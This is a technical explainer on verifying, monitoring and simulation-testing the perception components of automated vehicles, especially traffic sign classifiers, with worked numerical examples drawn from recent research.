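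A toy classifier with two pixels and two classes shows how a proof works. Let the pixels be *a* = 100 and *b* = 60 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and let the scores be

score for "60" = 3*a* − *b*

score for "80" = *a* + 2*b* − 10

The scores are 240 and 210, so the class is "60". Suppose each pixel can change by up to 5. A simple method bounds each score separately. The score for "60" can fall to 3 × 95 − 65 = 220, and the score for "80" can rise to 105 + 130 − 10 = 225. Since 225 is larger, this method cannot prove that the class stays "60". But 220 requires *a* = 95 and 225 requires *a* = 105, and *a* cannot have both values at once. Subtracting the scores first gives a lead of 2*a* − 3*b* + 10 for "60". Its smallest value is 190 − 195 + 10 = 5, at *a* = 95 and *b* = 65. The lead is always positive, which proves that the class stays "60" when each pixel changes by at most 5.

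The claim is false for a bound of 7. The image with *a* = 93 and *b* = 67 is a counterexample, because its scores are 212 and 217 and the class changes to "80".

Real networks are harder to verify because many of their units output zero whenever their input is negative. If the bounds don't determine whether a unit's input is negative, the tool may have to examine both cases. Twenty such units allow about a million combinations, so the tool may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

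In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 current tools performed. One benchmark has three networks trained on GTSRB, with weights mostly limited to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. The two most accurate networks classify about 95% and 96% of the test images correctly. The tools had to check 45 claims, covering three images per network at bounds of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, with up to eight minutes for each claim.

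No tool proved any of the claims. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples to 36 of them, the runner-up to 22 and a third tool to one. The other ten found none. Only 27 of the claims had a bound of 5 or more, so at least nine of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples changed no pixel by more than 3 levels out of 255, which is too little for a person to notice.

This is a bad result for these networks rather than for the tools. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about a general image classifier with 138 million weights. Four tools settled all 39 claims on a benchmark with a detector for Chinese traffic signs, proving 11 of them. Sign classifiers with ordinary weights may do better than the three in the competition. The tools also make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One long-term goal that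 Ladner and colleagues name is to have proofs that other software can check.

Proofs can also cover stickers, by limiting the size of the changed area instead of the change to each pixel. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses a method that classifies each image 666 times, each time with a different combination of two masks covering parts of it. If the classifier is right every time, no sticker up to the assumed size can change the final answer. At first this held for only 4.8% of GTSRB test images, because a mask often hides the symbol in the middle of the sign. Training on masked images raised the share to 60.0%. The share may be hard to raise much further for speed limits, since "60" and "80" look identical once a mask hides the first digit.

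### Why a pixel bound does not cover rain or a bent sign

Suppose the digits on a sign have a pixel value of 30 and the white background 220. A slight bend in the sign moves an edge by one pixel and changes some values by 190, although a driver sees the same sign. If fog has a pixel value of 200 and limits visibility to 100 metres, the digits seen from 37 metres change from 30 to about 144. Raindrops on the lens blur some areas and shift others. All these changes far exceed the largest bound in the competition.

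A larger bound does not help. Fog and bending need bounds larger than 95, but a bound of 95 already allows every pixel to become 125, which turns the sign into a plain grey square. No classifier can read that, so the claim would be false for any classifier.

The alternative is to describe the change with a few numbers, such as the density of the fog or the angle of the camera, and to verify the network over a range of their values. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) does this for changes of viewpoint. Its case study is a classifier that tells pilots whether the runway is visible. The method could certify only 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree, but the network had not been trained for robustness. A proof for fog would apply to real fog only as far as the formula for fog matches it, and the results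 of Agnihotri and colleagues give reason to doubt that the match is close.

### From a hazard to a test and a requirement

For a natural condition such as fog, a team should start with graded corruption, because it takes little effort and shows roughly where the classifier begins to fail. The team then needs real images near that level to measure the error rate. Suppose 0.5% of "30" signs are in fog with 50 to 100 metres of visibility, and the camera misreads 10% of them. This adds only 0.05 percentage points to the camera's overall error rate, so fog, like roadworks, needs its own target. If the classifier can't meet it, the designers can limit the operational design domain to visibility of at least 100 metres and require the car to detect thicker fog.

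The team needs to test stickers and graffiti on real signs with the complete car, because the car's memory can reverse the result of a laboratory test. Fleet data can be used to estimate how often accidental damage occurs, but not how often deliberate tampering will, because the person responsible chooses the sign and the method and can repeat whatever works. A requirement for tampering should therefore limit the consequences. For example, the car must not brake hard because of a camera reading alone if the map gives a much higher speed limit. ISO 21448 excludes security threats, so the team has to cover tampering in its security analysis.

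Formal verification suits small disturbances that engineers can define exactly, such as camera noise or rounding errors. A team might require a proof for 95% of a fixed set of images at a bound of 2, which it can check again after each retraining. The requirement can be limited to the most serious errors. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* gives a "30" read as any higher limit the worst severity grade, 2, and a "30" read as 20 a grade of 1. The team could therefore ask for a proof that no change within the bound turns a "30" into a higher limit. This is easier to prove than ruling out every change of class, and it covers the error that makes the car speed up near a school.

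## Detecting untrustworthy outputs while driving

A classifier that has passed all its tests will still misread some signs on the road, and a run-time monitor has to catch these errors as they happen. If the monitor rejects a reading, the car uses a fallback, such as the lower of the previous speed limit and the one on the map.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they examine. Some check whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain, for example from its position. Others compare the image with the training images before the model processes it. A third group uses the model's output or internal values. The simplest monitor in this group rejects any output with a softmax score below a threshold such as 0.9, but wrong outputs often score above it.

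### Counting caught errors and false alarms

Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs and its classifier misreads 200 of them. A monitor rejects 80% of the misreadings and 5% of the 9,800 correct readings, which is 160 wrong readings and 490 correct ones. The car accepts the other 9,350 readings, of which 40 are wrong. The error rate among accepted readings is therefore 0.43%, compared with 2% without the monitor.

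In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures for such results. In their simplest form, each is a share of all outputs. Safety gain is the share that are wrong and rejected (1.6% here), residual hazard is the share that are wrong and accepted (0.4%), and availability cost is the share that are correct but rejected (4.9%).

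Three quarters of this monitor's alarms are false, and the proportion rises as the classifier improves. If the classifier misreads only 20 signs in 10,000, the same monitor catches 16 errors and raises 499 false alarms, so 97% of its alarms are false. A stricter monitor catches more errors but also rejects more correct readings. If it caught 95% of the original 200 errors and rejected 20% of the correct readings, the error rate among accepted readings would fall to 0.13%, but it would reject almost 2,000 correct readings.

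These counts treat all errors alike, but the general definitions of the three measures let a team weight each error by its consequences. False alarms can also make the car less safe, for example if the monitor rejects a correct "30" near a school and the fallback is to keep the old limit of 50. Guerin and colleagues found a similar effect for a drone choosing an emergency landing place, where rejecting a safe place could force it to land somewhere worse.

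### SafeML II and the distance between images

SafeML II is a monitor developed by Aslansefat and colleagues. Before release, it scales the training images to 30 by 30 pixels and separates their red, green and blue values. For each class, it stores the distribution of these values at every pixel. On the road, it collects 15 new images in a buffer. After the classifier labels them, the monitor compares their pixel values with the stored distributions for the class the classifier assigned.

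The comparison gives a statistical distance, and the Wasserstein distance is the most useful of the five that the paper considers. Suppose one pixel has the values 100, 120, 140 and 160 in four training images of the "60" sign, and 40, 60, 120 and 140 in four new images. With two lists of equal length, the program can sort both, pair the values in order and average the differences:

(|100 − 40| + |120 − 60| + |140 − 120| + |160 − 140|) / 4 = (60 + 60 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 40

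The Wasserstein distance equals the area between the two cumulative curves, which give the share of images at or below each pixel value. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the curves, here 0.5. Darkening the two darkest new images to values of 0 and 20 would raise the Wasserstein distance to 60 but leave the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance at 0.5.

Small samples differ by chance, so SafeML II adds a bootstrap test. The program pools the old and new values, then draws two random groups from the pool and measures the distance between them, repeating the draw 1,000 times. It keeps the original distance only if fewer than 5% of the random distances are at least as large. In the example with four values in each group, far more than 5% of random draws give a distance of at least 40, so the program would discard the original distance.

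Safety experts set a threshold for each distance measure in advance. If the distance is below the threshold, the car accepts the classifier's answer. If it is slightly above, by about 5% in the paper's example, the car collects more images or consults the map or nearby vehicles. If it is far above, the car calls the driver or a remote operator. The paper states the rule backwards in one sentence, but its description of the procedure makes the intended direction clear.

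The classifier had an accuracy of 0.9797 in the GTSRB test. The 15 images of the "60" sign that it misread differed from the training images mainly in the middle of the sign, where the digits are. Aslansefat and colleagues also used the distances to estimate the classifier's accuracy on five safety-critical classes. The Wasserstein distance gave the best estimate for three of them, but another distance did better for the crossroads sign, as did a simple statistical lower bound for the yield sign.

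This is weaker evidence than a count of caught errors and false alarms. The researchers knew which images the classifier had misread and could examine them as a group, but a car's buffer contains whatever the camera has just seen. If all 15 images show the same sign, they are nearly identical. In the example above, an ordinary sign with a value of 130 in every frame would still have a distance of 20 from the training values, because a single sign lacks the variety of a whole class. If the buffer collects images of 15 different "60" signs, it may take hours to fill, and one misread sign among them will hardly change the distance.

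Even in the faster case, the buffer causes a delay of 0.6 seconds, because it needs fifteen images at 25 images a second. A car at 80 km/h travels 13 metres in that time. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not handle a sudden change in such a short time. The method also works only for classifiers, and comparing images pixel by pixel requires the signs to line up.

### Choosing the sample size and threshold

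Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, replace the experts' guesses about buffer size and threshold with a procedure. They choose the buffer size by power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For a comparison of two averages, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a standard approximation is

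*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²

where *n* is the number of samples in each group and *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. By this rule, a buffer of 15 reliably detects only a shift of about one standard deviation. Detecting half of that takes about 64 images.

Their main experiment used a simulator and a model that classified driving styles. The analysis gave a maximum of 91 samples, which they raised to a buffer of 120, or four seconds of simulated driving. A car at 80 km/h covers 89 metres in that time, so if its sign reader used this buffer, the car might pass a sign before the monitor decided.

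The alarm threshold was based on the distance between the training data and examples that the model got wrong during development. It was then raised in small steps to count how many wrong and correct batches would trigger an alarm at each step. A batch counted as correct if at least 96 of its 120 outputs were right, and as wrong only if all 120 were wrong. Although this excluded the batches in between, which are the hardest to judge, the monitor still separated correct from wrong batches much less well for dangerous driving than for moderate driving.

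Farhad and colleagues also tested the method on GTSRB. Their classifier was 99.73% accurate, which left too few errors to study, so they withheld one class from training. Most of the errors then came from this unknown class, and a suitable threshold completely separated wrong classifications from correct ones. They compared numbers from the network's last layer instead of raw pixels, which avoids having to line up the signs. The result is encouraging for detecting new sign designs, but it is weak evidence that the method would detect errors on familiar signs that the classifier misreads in bad light.

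### Estimating the error rate from the conditions

An uncertainty wrapper estimates the probability that a particular output is wrong. It treats the classifier as a black box and uses information about the conditions, such as rain, darkness, haze and dirt on the lens. During development, a decision tree groups images that are about equally likely to be misclassified, such as those of signs in heavy rain at night. The developers then count the errors in each group on new images and calculate a cautious upper bound on its error rate. On the road, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and outputs that group's bound. It can also check whether the car is outside the area the classifier was designed for.

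The 2023 version by Groß and colleagues combines successive frames. The car adopts the class that most frames agree on, and the wrapper adds four facts about the sequence to the conditions:

- the share of frames that agree with the adopted class
- the number of frames so far
- the number of different classes among the readings
- the summed certainty of the frames that agree.

On the artificially degraded GTSRB sequences described earlier, voting reduced the average error rate over the ten steps of a sequence from 7.89% to 5.57%. Groß and colleagues measured the quality of the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated error probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 0.1 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The score was 0.0661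 for the older wrapper on single frames, 0.0498 when voting was added, and 0.0356 for the new version.

Multiplying the error estimates for individual frames is simpler, but it can understate the risk because errors in successive frames are related. If three frames each have an error probability of 10%, multiplication gives 0.1%, while the true figure could be close to 10%. In the experiment, multiplication made the estimates far too optimistic, even though its Brier score was a respectable 0.0490. A good Brier score therefore does not guarantee that the estimates are cautious enough.

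For 65.9% of cases, the new wrapper gave its lowest estimate, an error probability of 0.72%, at a confidence level of 99.9%. That is useful, but far above one error in 50,000. A bound of 0.72% needs at least 960 calibration images in the group, even if the classifier reads all of them correctly. It also assumes that the images are independent, but they came from only 392 recorded approaches, each altered 28 times. A real car would also have to measure haze or dirt on a sign correctly, which is difficult.

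### Repeated runs with dropout

Many networks are trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some units at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same image through the network several times, with different units off each time. If the answers vary, the monitor treats the output as doubtful.

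Suppose 20 runs on one image give "60" 19 times and "80" once, while 20 runs on another give "60" 11 times and "80" nine times. A common measure of the disagreement is the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of runs that gave each class. The entropy is 0.20 for the first image and 0.69 for the second, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system would accept the first output and reject the second.

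The method needs no new sensor, and a network trained with dropout, like the one Aslansefat and colleagues used, needs no retraining. But running the network 20 times takes roughly 20 times the computation. All the runs also use weights learned from the same images, so they can all produce the same wrong answer. If a new sign design closely resembles "60" and the network has never seen it, all 20 runs may return "60".

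### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible classes instead of a single one. Boursinos and Koutsoukos first train a network to convert each image into 128 numbers, so that images of the same class end up close together. For a new image, the program finds the most similar training images. It then scores each candidate class by counting how many of these neighbours belong to a different class.

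Suppose eight of the ten nearest neighbours are "60" signs and two are "80" signs. Then "60" scores 2 and "80" scores 8. The program compares these scores with those of, say, 1,000 labelled calibration images not used for training. If 50 of them score 2 or more for their true class, "60" gets a value of 0.05. If three score 8 or more, "80" gets 0.003. The program keeps every class whose value exceeds a chosen error rate *ε*. With *ε* = 0.01 it outputs only "60", while with *ε* = 0.001 it outputs both classes and the car has to wait for a better image.

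If the new and calibration images are independent draws from the same conditions, the set will omit the true class in at most about *ε* of cases. With *ε* = 0.017, Boursinos and Koutsoukos measured 1.7% errors on randomly selected frames but 5.6% on complete sequences of unseen signs. The guarantee failed on the sequences, which are the case that matters for a car, because successive frames of a sign are related. When they added their rule of waiting for several identical answers, the system never reached a decision with *ε* below 0.003. Each image took about a millisecond on a desktop computer, so speed was not a problem.

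### A monitor with readable rules

Engineers cannot easily check a monitor that is itself a neural network. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor built from ten fuzzy rules instead. Each rule describes typical conditions and predicts whether a vehicle detector will work reliably in them. A rule applies more strongly the closer current conditions are to the ones it describes. One of the two rules that predict unreliable detection describes a dark, low-contrast image of a city street on a clear night. An engineer can read such a rule and exclude those conditions from the operational design domain.

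According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors while maintaining availability, but the results support only the claim about availability. Within the permitted conditions, the detector missed at least one object in about 41% of the images. The fuzzy monitor caught about 4% of these errors, while a monitor that raised alarms at random caught about half. The fuzzy monitor reduced availability by only 1.4%, compared with 24% for the random one, largely because it seldom raised an alarm.

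Its safety gain was zero for misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car. Salvi and colleagues argue that excluding the bad conditions had left little to gain. That is plausible for these misses, since only about 0.5% of the images contained one, but not for missed objects in general. The rules seem more useful for choosing the operating conditions than for catching errors on the road.

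### Does an unusual image mean a wrong answer?

Many monitors try to detect out-of-distribution inputs, on the assumption that a network is reliable on images like its training data and unreliable on others. A classifier with 43 classes is certainly unreliable on a sign outside them, but it is less clear that it is unreliable on a familiar sign in unfamiliar light.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested whether detecting unusual images is enough to catch a network's errors. They simulated a perfect detector by rejecting exactly the images they knew came from outside the normal test set. They used 27 collections of unusual images and two networks. Even when the unusual images showed unknown classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified some normal images.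 It missed more when the unusual images were altered versions of normal ones, and it also rejected many correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the wrong answers they catch, a standard that *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also adopts. In their brightness example, a network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% of moderately brightened ones and 37.9% of very bright ones. A monitor that rejects all the moderately brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. There is also no natural point at which a brightened image becomes unusual.

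Dario and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, still see a use for detecting unusual images. They tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked the aircraft's position and angle, another checked image properties such as brightness and the number of edges, and the third checked the network's internal numbers. The last column follows from their results.

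| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong and accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unusual image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal numbers | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together roughly halved the number of accepted errors. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and the remaining outputs were only slightly more reliable than the full set. The check for unusual images did little better than rejecting images at random, which would have left the error rate at 20.2%.

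The check for unusual images was much better at catching errors on deliberately corrupted images. With the mildest level of added noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of the images. The check caught all of these errors, while the monitor of internal numbers caught about an eighth of them. However, the check did this by rejecting almost every image, including most of the 68% that the network had processed correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

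A network can also fail to recognise the content of an image that looks normal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes rejecting an output if the internal features that the network needs for the task are absent, even if the output is confident. For a sign reader, this might mean rejecting "60" when none of the network's internal features has responded to a digit.

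An unusual image is a poor predictor of a wrong answer, but it can still be a good reason for caution because the error rate measured in tests may no longer apply. A traffic sign recognition system therefore needs one check for unfamiliar images and another for errors on ordinary ones, and the team should evaluate both by the errors they catch.

### Predicting danger when conditions change

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that monitors the risk of collision directly. The program predicts a car's next five positions and calculates how close the car will come to an obstacle. It then subtracts a margin based on recent prediction errors and raises an alarm if the result is too small.

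The margin comes from adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its permitted error rate after every step:

new rate = old rate + *γ* × (target rate − *e*)

Here *e* is 1 if the last margin was too small and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and *γ* = 0.005, each failure lowers the permitted failure rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the margin, and each success raises the rate by 0.05 points. In the long run, the margin fails in 10% of steps, however much the conditions change. But by the paper's formula, the average failure rate after 1,000 steps could still be up to 18 percentage points from the target.

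Lin and colleagues also retrain the position-predicting program on situations where its predictions were poor. In one test, a simulated small race car lost five of its 21 laser measurements. Without a margin, the monitor predicted 48% of the violations of a minimum distance to the walls and raised almost no false alarms. With the adaptive margin and retraining, it predicted 94%, but about a quarter of its alarms were false.

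The method assumes that the positions of the car and the obstacles are known without error, but a perception component may get these wrong. It also needs feedback soon after each prediction on whether it was correct. A car can measure where it was a moment ago, but it has no similar way to confirm what the last sign showed, so a sign recognition system would need a substitute, such as an up-to-date map.

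### Judging the monitor in the whole car

A vehicle can perform poorly even when results on single images are good. Guerin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. Their monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly between frames. They ran the scenario 53 times, mostly with disturbances such as smoke, rain or sun glare.

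In a frame-by-frame evaluation, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and reduced availability by only 6.5%. Over whole runs, however, it prevented only half of the collisions. Without it, about 15% of runs would have ended in a collision. The car also lost 80% of its driving time, because a single alarm stopped it for the rest of the run. Each run lasted 220 frames, so even a small rate of false alarms per frame was enough to stop the car early.

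A gentler fallback, such as easing off the accelerator until the next clear reading, would delay the vehicle less but might prevent fewer accidents. The team therefore has to test the monitor and the fallback together. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how researchers do this by simulating the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then comparing the number of accidents avoided with the number of unnecessary interventions.

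## Testing in simulators, with and without a human driver

To compare a car with and without its monitor, testers have to repeat the same scenario exactly, which is practical only in a simulator. A simulator also computes how a wrong output changes the vehicle's motion and how that motion changes the next images. A car that misreads "30" as "80" speeds up, reaches the next sign sooner and has fewer frames to correct the error.

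In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) call this cycle of sensing, processing and acting closed-loop behaviour. Such loops tolerate some errors by design, so an image that fools the network may not affect the driving. But the loop can also create problems that tests on still images miss. For example, a hard turn changes the effective range of roof-mounted sensors.

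### Rendered images, error models and real hardware

The most direct method is to render camera images of a virtual road and feed them to the real classifier. This runs the complete software, including the tracker and the speed controller, and the testers know what every image contains without labelling it. However, as with other artificial test images, the classifier may make different errors on rendered signs than on real ones. Virtual worlds are also expensive to build. The widely used simulator CARLA started with two towns and 4.3 kilometres of road (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*). If a car has cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light), the simulator must produce consistent data for all three.

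Wong and colleagues simulate the output of the perception component rather than the images it receives. A test engineer sketches the road and the movements of other road users, which takes minutes. A perception error model then turns this true description into the output the real software would probably have produced, including errors such as missed vehicles, misplaced boxes and phantom objects. The researchers trained the model by comparing the real software's outputs on recorded drives with the labels. Their best version also accounts for the surroundings, such as which pedestrians are hidden from the sensors.

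They then gave a planning program real perception outputs from recorded drives or simulated ones, and counted the scenarios in which the planned path led to a collision. The third column of the table follows from the paper's measures.

| Simulated perception | Collisions reproduced | False collisions per 100 real ones | Difference in planned position after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 58.2% | 10 | 9.5 cm |
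| Random errors, the same for all objects | 92.7% | 169 | 15.9 cm |
| Learned errors that depend on the surroundings | 74.3% | 14 | 5.6 cm |

A simulator that assumes perfect perception therefore misses about two in five of these collisions. Simple random errors reproduce nearly all of them but add even more collisions that would not have happened. For a basic cruise control program, the learned error model reproduced 74.1% of the collisions. For perfect perception with the same program, the paper reports that 32.4% were reproduced, but it also reports an overlap of 52.9%. These figures contradict each other because the overlap can't exceed the share reproduced.

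An error model can reproduce only the kinds of error in its training data, so it won't reveal that the classifier misreads a new sign design. The team also needs a new error model whenever it retrains the classifier.

Simulations on an office computer can also hide delays. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the car's real computer, and sometimes its brakes or steering, to the simulator. This shows whether the software finishes its calculations in time and, if the brakes are connected, how quickly they respond, but it doesn't make the camera images more realistic. Waabi's *Mixed Reality Testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a version in which a real vehicle drives on a closed course while the system blends a virtual world into its surroundings. Engineers can then test real tyres and brakes without risking injuries from collisions with the virtual cars.

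### Describing a scenario and searching it for failures

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, took one scenario from a written description to a test track. They first built a virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from laser scans and photographs. In the scenario, an automated car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on.

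A short program defines the scenario and the values that can vary. The pedestrian starts 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres before stopping, and waits for 1 to 3 seconds. The researchers also wrote a formula for the safety requirement, which is that the centres of the car and the pedestrian must always be more than 2.5 metres apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, which leaves about 40 centimetres in front of it.

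With a formula, the computer can calculate by how much each run passes or fails. A run with a smallest distance of 2.6 metres passes by 0.1 metres, and one with 2.2 metres fails by 0.3 metres. Of 1,294 simulated variants, about 2% failed. The failures followed no simple pattern in the three values, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed them. The 2% is not a failure rate for real roads, because the program drew all values within each range with equal probability, which is not how real pedestrians behave.

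With more parameters, testers can't try every combination. Tuncali and colleagues use covering arrays, lists of tests that include every combination of values for any few parameters. For the 180 combinations of light, weather, distance and dirt in the earlier data table, 20 well-chosen tests include every pair of values. Running these tests finds a failure that needs low sun and dirt together, but may miss one that also needs rain.

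A search can also use its earlier results to choose new scenarios. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a pedestrian warning system with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a set of ten scenarios and favours those in which the car comes closest to the pedestrian. It combines speeds and positions from these scenarios, makes small random changes, runs the new scenarios and repeats this for 150 minutes. All 800 scenarios it returned ended in a collision or a near miss. The search is good at finding such cases, but its results don't measure how often they occur in traffic.

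### Estimating how often rare failures occur

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) estimates the probability of a braking failure too rare to observe in ordinary simulation. In the CARLA simulator, one car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind. The car in front brakes abruptly, and the follower applies its emergency brakes if its camera software detects an obstacle within 10 metres. A run counts as a crash if the distance between them falls below 2 metres.

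The detector had learned from real street photographs and CARLA's images are artificial, so the researchers used an error model in place of the detector. They trained the model on 37,498 labelled objects from the same photo collection. It uses a vehicle's type, position and angle, and how much of it is hidden, to estimate the probability that the detector would detect it.

The detector rarely misses a vehicle in many successive frames, so ordinary simulation would need an enormous number of runs to produce a crash. Importance sampling makes errors more frequent, then corrects the results for this. Suppose a detector misses a vehicle in 1% of frames, independently, and a crash needs three misses in a row, so the true crash probability is one in a million. If the simulator raises the miss rate to 50%, one run in eight crashes. Each crash is then counted as (0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008 of a crash,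 so the estimated probability is 0.000008 / 8, or one in a million.

The hard part is raising the error rate in the right places. Innes and Ramamoorthy used ten rounds of 100 simulations to learn how the detection rate should vary with the distance between the cars. The resulting program left the detection rate almost unchanged at long distances and lowered it where a miss would prevent the car from stopping in time.

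| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal detection rate | 0 in 10,000 runs | 0 |
| Detection rate of 50% throughout | 748 in 1,000 runs | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Detection rate learned for each distance | 52 in 100 runs | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed 50% rate caused many crashes, but most of them involved extremely unlikely sequences of errors. The resulting estimate was about 18,000 times higher after 1,000 runs than after 100. The adaptive estimate is more stable, but its standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ is almost as large as the estimate itself.

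The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is unreliable as the crash probability of a real car because the calculation multiplies the error probabilities of successive frames. This assumes that the errors are independent given the distance and the other listed facts. Real errors tend to persist from frame to frame, as the sign sequences in GTSRB showed. If one vehicle in 100,000 has an unusual shape that the detector misses in every frame, the crash probability in this scenario is at least 10⁻⁵, which is two billion times the estimate.

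Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their error model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections, and cannot produce phantom obstacles. The method is more useful for comparing two braking designs under the same assumptions, or for finding the distances at which errors are most dangerous.

### Confirming a sample on the track

Fremont and colleagues chose seven of their simulated variants to run on the track. A real car running Apollo, an open-source driving program, made the turn while a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

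| Result in the simulator | Variants | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe variants | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and far from unsafe variants | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was a good guide to where unsafe runs might occur. Five of the eight runs it predicted to be unsafe were unsafe (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs it predicted to be safe were safe (93.3%). With so few runs, the true shares could be anywhere from about 24% to 91% for the unsafe predictions and from 68% to almost 100% for the safe ones, even if the runs were independent.

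The researchers replayed the recordings to find likely causes. In the collision, the perception component had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. But they attributed four of the six unsafe runs to the planning software, which kept switching between giving way and driving on, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. Testing the detector alone would not have revealed the problems in those five runs.

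The runs on the track also varied widely. In one variant, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs, partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand. When the researchers entered the actual timings into the simulator, the simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because of a slight slope. They concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

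### A parking system with a learned detector

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) applies the same sequence to automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at the entrance and the car parks itself. The safety goal is to avoid hitting a pedestrian while the car is moving. In the main scenario, two pedestrians walk out from between parked cars, and the nearer one may hide the other.

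The operational design domain limits the speed to 2.8 metres per second (10 km/h), and the car must be able to brake at 7 m/s². It can therefore stop within 0.56 metres once it starts braking, or within about two metres if detection and processing take half a second. A detector that misses a pedestrian is thus an immediate danger at two metres but not at 30. Esen and Liao accordingly require correct positions within a safety distance, but they express the distance and the permitted error as symbols without values.

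They also changed how they trained the detector. The usual method rewards a predicted box for matching the labelled box closely, so a box that cuts off a pedestrian's arm can still score well. Their method penalises boxes that do not contain the whole person. In the simulator, the new detector made about as many accurate predictions as the usual one but fewer unsafe ones.

In another test, the team placed an animal in the simulated car park. The detector usually failed to recognise animals because its training images contained none. A monitor compared the detector's output with separate estimates of depth and motion, found that they conflicted and triggered a stop. The team can then add animals to the training data and repeat the tests.

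This is a useful example of how requirements, search, monitoring and retraining fit together. It is weak evidence for how the detector would perform in a real car park, because the detector was trained and tested on images from the same simulator. This makes it perform well in the simulator, but the team would still have to find out whether it recognises real people.

### The same tests in two simulators

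Borg and colleagues checked how much test results depend on the choice of simulator. They tested the same pedestrian warning system, PeVi, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a deliberately simple scene in which a car drives along a straight road and one pedestrian crosses from the right. They removed buildings and shadows, matched the lighting, and varied only the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates.

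They ran the genetic search 40 times in each simulator and got 400 dangerous scenarios from each. A scenario counted as a safety violation if PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian and there was a collision or near miss. There were 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. They then ran each scenario in the other simulator.

| Original simulator | Violations found | Still violations in the other simulator | Pedestrian now detected | No longer dangerous |
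|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

PeVi also failed in Pro-SiVIC in 38 scenarios where it had detected the pedestrian in PreScan. The totals were similar even though the results of individual tests differed greatly. A team that used only one simulator would have drawn the wrong general conclusions about when PeVi fails. The only consistent finding was that PeVi failed in every scenario where the car drove at 72 km/h or more.

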